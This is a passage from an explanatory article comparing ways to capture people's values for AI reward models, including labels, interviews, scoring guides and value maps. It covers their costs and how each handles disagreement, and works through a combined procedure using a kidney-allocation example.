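Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they aren't trying to predict what people would choose. A profile can make advice sound more like Maria without showing whether she would agree with it. The method also worked less well for people who put power or achievement first, perhaps because language models tend to give cautious, considerate advice by default.

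### Costs and disagreements

Training requires far more scores than interviews, so the computation per score can matter more than the computation used to interview people. If a transcript is 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and training requires a million scores, a verbal reward model would have to process three billion tokens of transcript for one person. By comparison, Moral Graph Elicitation used about 35,000 tokens per participant, or 17.5 million for all 500.

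| Specification | What each person gives | Work needed for each score | What a person can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | About 15 seconds per label in Blair and colleagues' studies | A small model runs once | Single labels, and the weights if the model is simple |
| Interview transcript | 16 to 18 minutes in the same studies | A language model reads the transcript and the case | What they said, but not how the model interprets it |
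| Scoring guide | Ratings and suggestions for up to 20 requests in Hitzig and colleagues' study | A language model checks each criterion | Criteria and their weights |
| Map of values | A median of 15 minutes | A language model identifies the situation and rates the response against a value | Their own card |
| Questionnaire profile | 57 ratings | A language model would have to judge which values matter and whether the response reflects them | Their scores |

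Developers can make training much cheaper by having a language model score a sample of cases, then training a small model to imitate those scores. But the small model could learn something that differs from the readable document, so people would need to check its decisions too.

The specifications also differ in how they handle disagreement. Pooled labels tend to favour whatever wins the most comparisons, even if a minority cares much more. Developers who have one transcript per person can build a separate reward model for each person and combine the models' outputs by vote, as *WeBuildAI* did, but this multiplies the computation needed for each score by the number of people.

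Scoring guides can hide disagreement by averaging people's ratings. If eight people rate a criterion 9 and eight rate it −9, the average is 0, the same as if nobody cared. Hitzig and colleagues published the full ratings as well as the short guides, so others can look for such splits.

A map of values is meant to avoid averaging. In the abortion example, the value that women with relevant experience mentioned most often rose towards the top under PageRank, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. This suggests the method can pick up expertise a simple vote would miss, though this is evidence from only one value. Klingefjord and colleagues say people's values truly conflicted about 4% of the time, and in those cases the map offers no recommendation.

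### One procedure that combines the methods

Labelling could come first to provide evidence, followed by conversation to help explain it. Suppose Maria labels 60 pairs of kidney patients, and the developers keep 20 pairs for testing. A simple model fitted to the other 40 gives 0.10 points for each year of life gained and 0.10 for each year waited.

An interviewer then asks her to explain a choice. Patient A would gain 20 years and had waited one year, while B would gain 15 and had waited seven. She chose B "because seven years of dialysis is dangerous". A language model uses her answer to draft a rule that ignores waiting time until a patient has waited six years, then adds one point.

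The rule and the fitted model both favour B in that pair, so the developers need pairs where they disagree. In one, A would gain 20 years and has waited one, while B would gain 18 and has waited four:

| | Patient A | Patient B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to labels | 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1 | 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 | B |
| Drafted rule | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 | 1.8 + 0 = 1.8 | A |

Maria judges 12 pairs of this kind, and the rule predicts nine of her choices. In the other three, she chooses a patient who has waited exactly five years. The interviewer shows her these cases, and she decides the extra point should start at five years.

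The corrected rule will fit the cases that prompted the correction, so the developers need fresh pairs to test it. They also check it against the 20 labels they kept back. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) uses a similar safeguard, accepting a new set of rules only if accuracy on earlier cases doesn't fall. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) checks each proposed criterion against a user's past choices and discards those that don't fit.

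If Maria has really changed her mind, the corrected rule may do worse on her old labels. The developers should then ask her to judge some of those pairs again a few days later, without the interviewer.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, though mostly in other settings.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Label | Well tested. Simple models predicted about 90% of people's choices between kidney patients. |
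| Explain | Partly tested. Reflective dialogue improved on explained examples in both of Blair and colleagues' studies, but labels won on driving dilemmas. |
| Derive a rule | Partly tested. Bell and colleagues turned reasons into principles, but people's preference for the resulting list may have had little to do with the reasons. |
| Test it on new cases | Routine for models fitted to labels. Nobody in these studies used new cases to choose between a person's stated rule and a model of their moral choices, then revised the rule. |
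| Correct it | Partly tested. People in *WeBuildAI* adjusted their own scoring rules, but models learned from their choices usually predicted better. |

The result would be a short formula that Maria can read and a computer can apply with very little computation. But none of these studies ran all five steps together, or compared them with using the same time to collect more labels.
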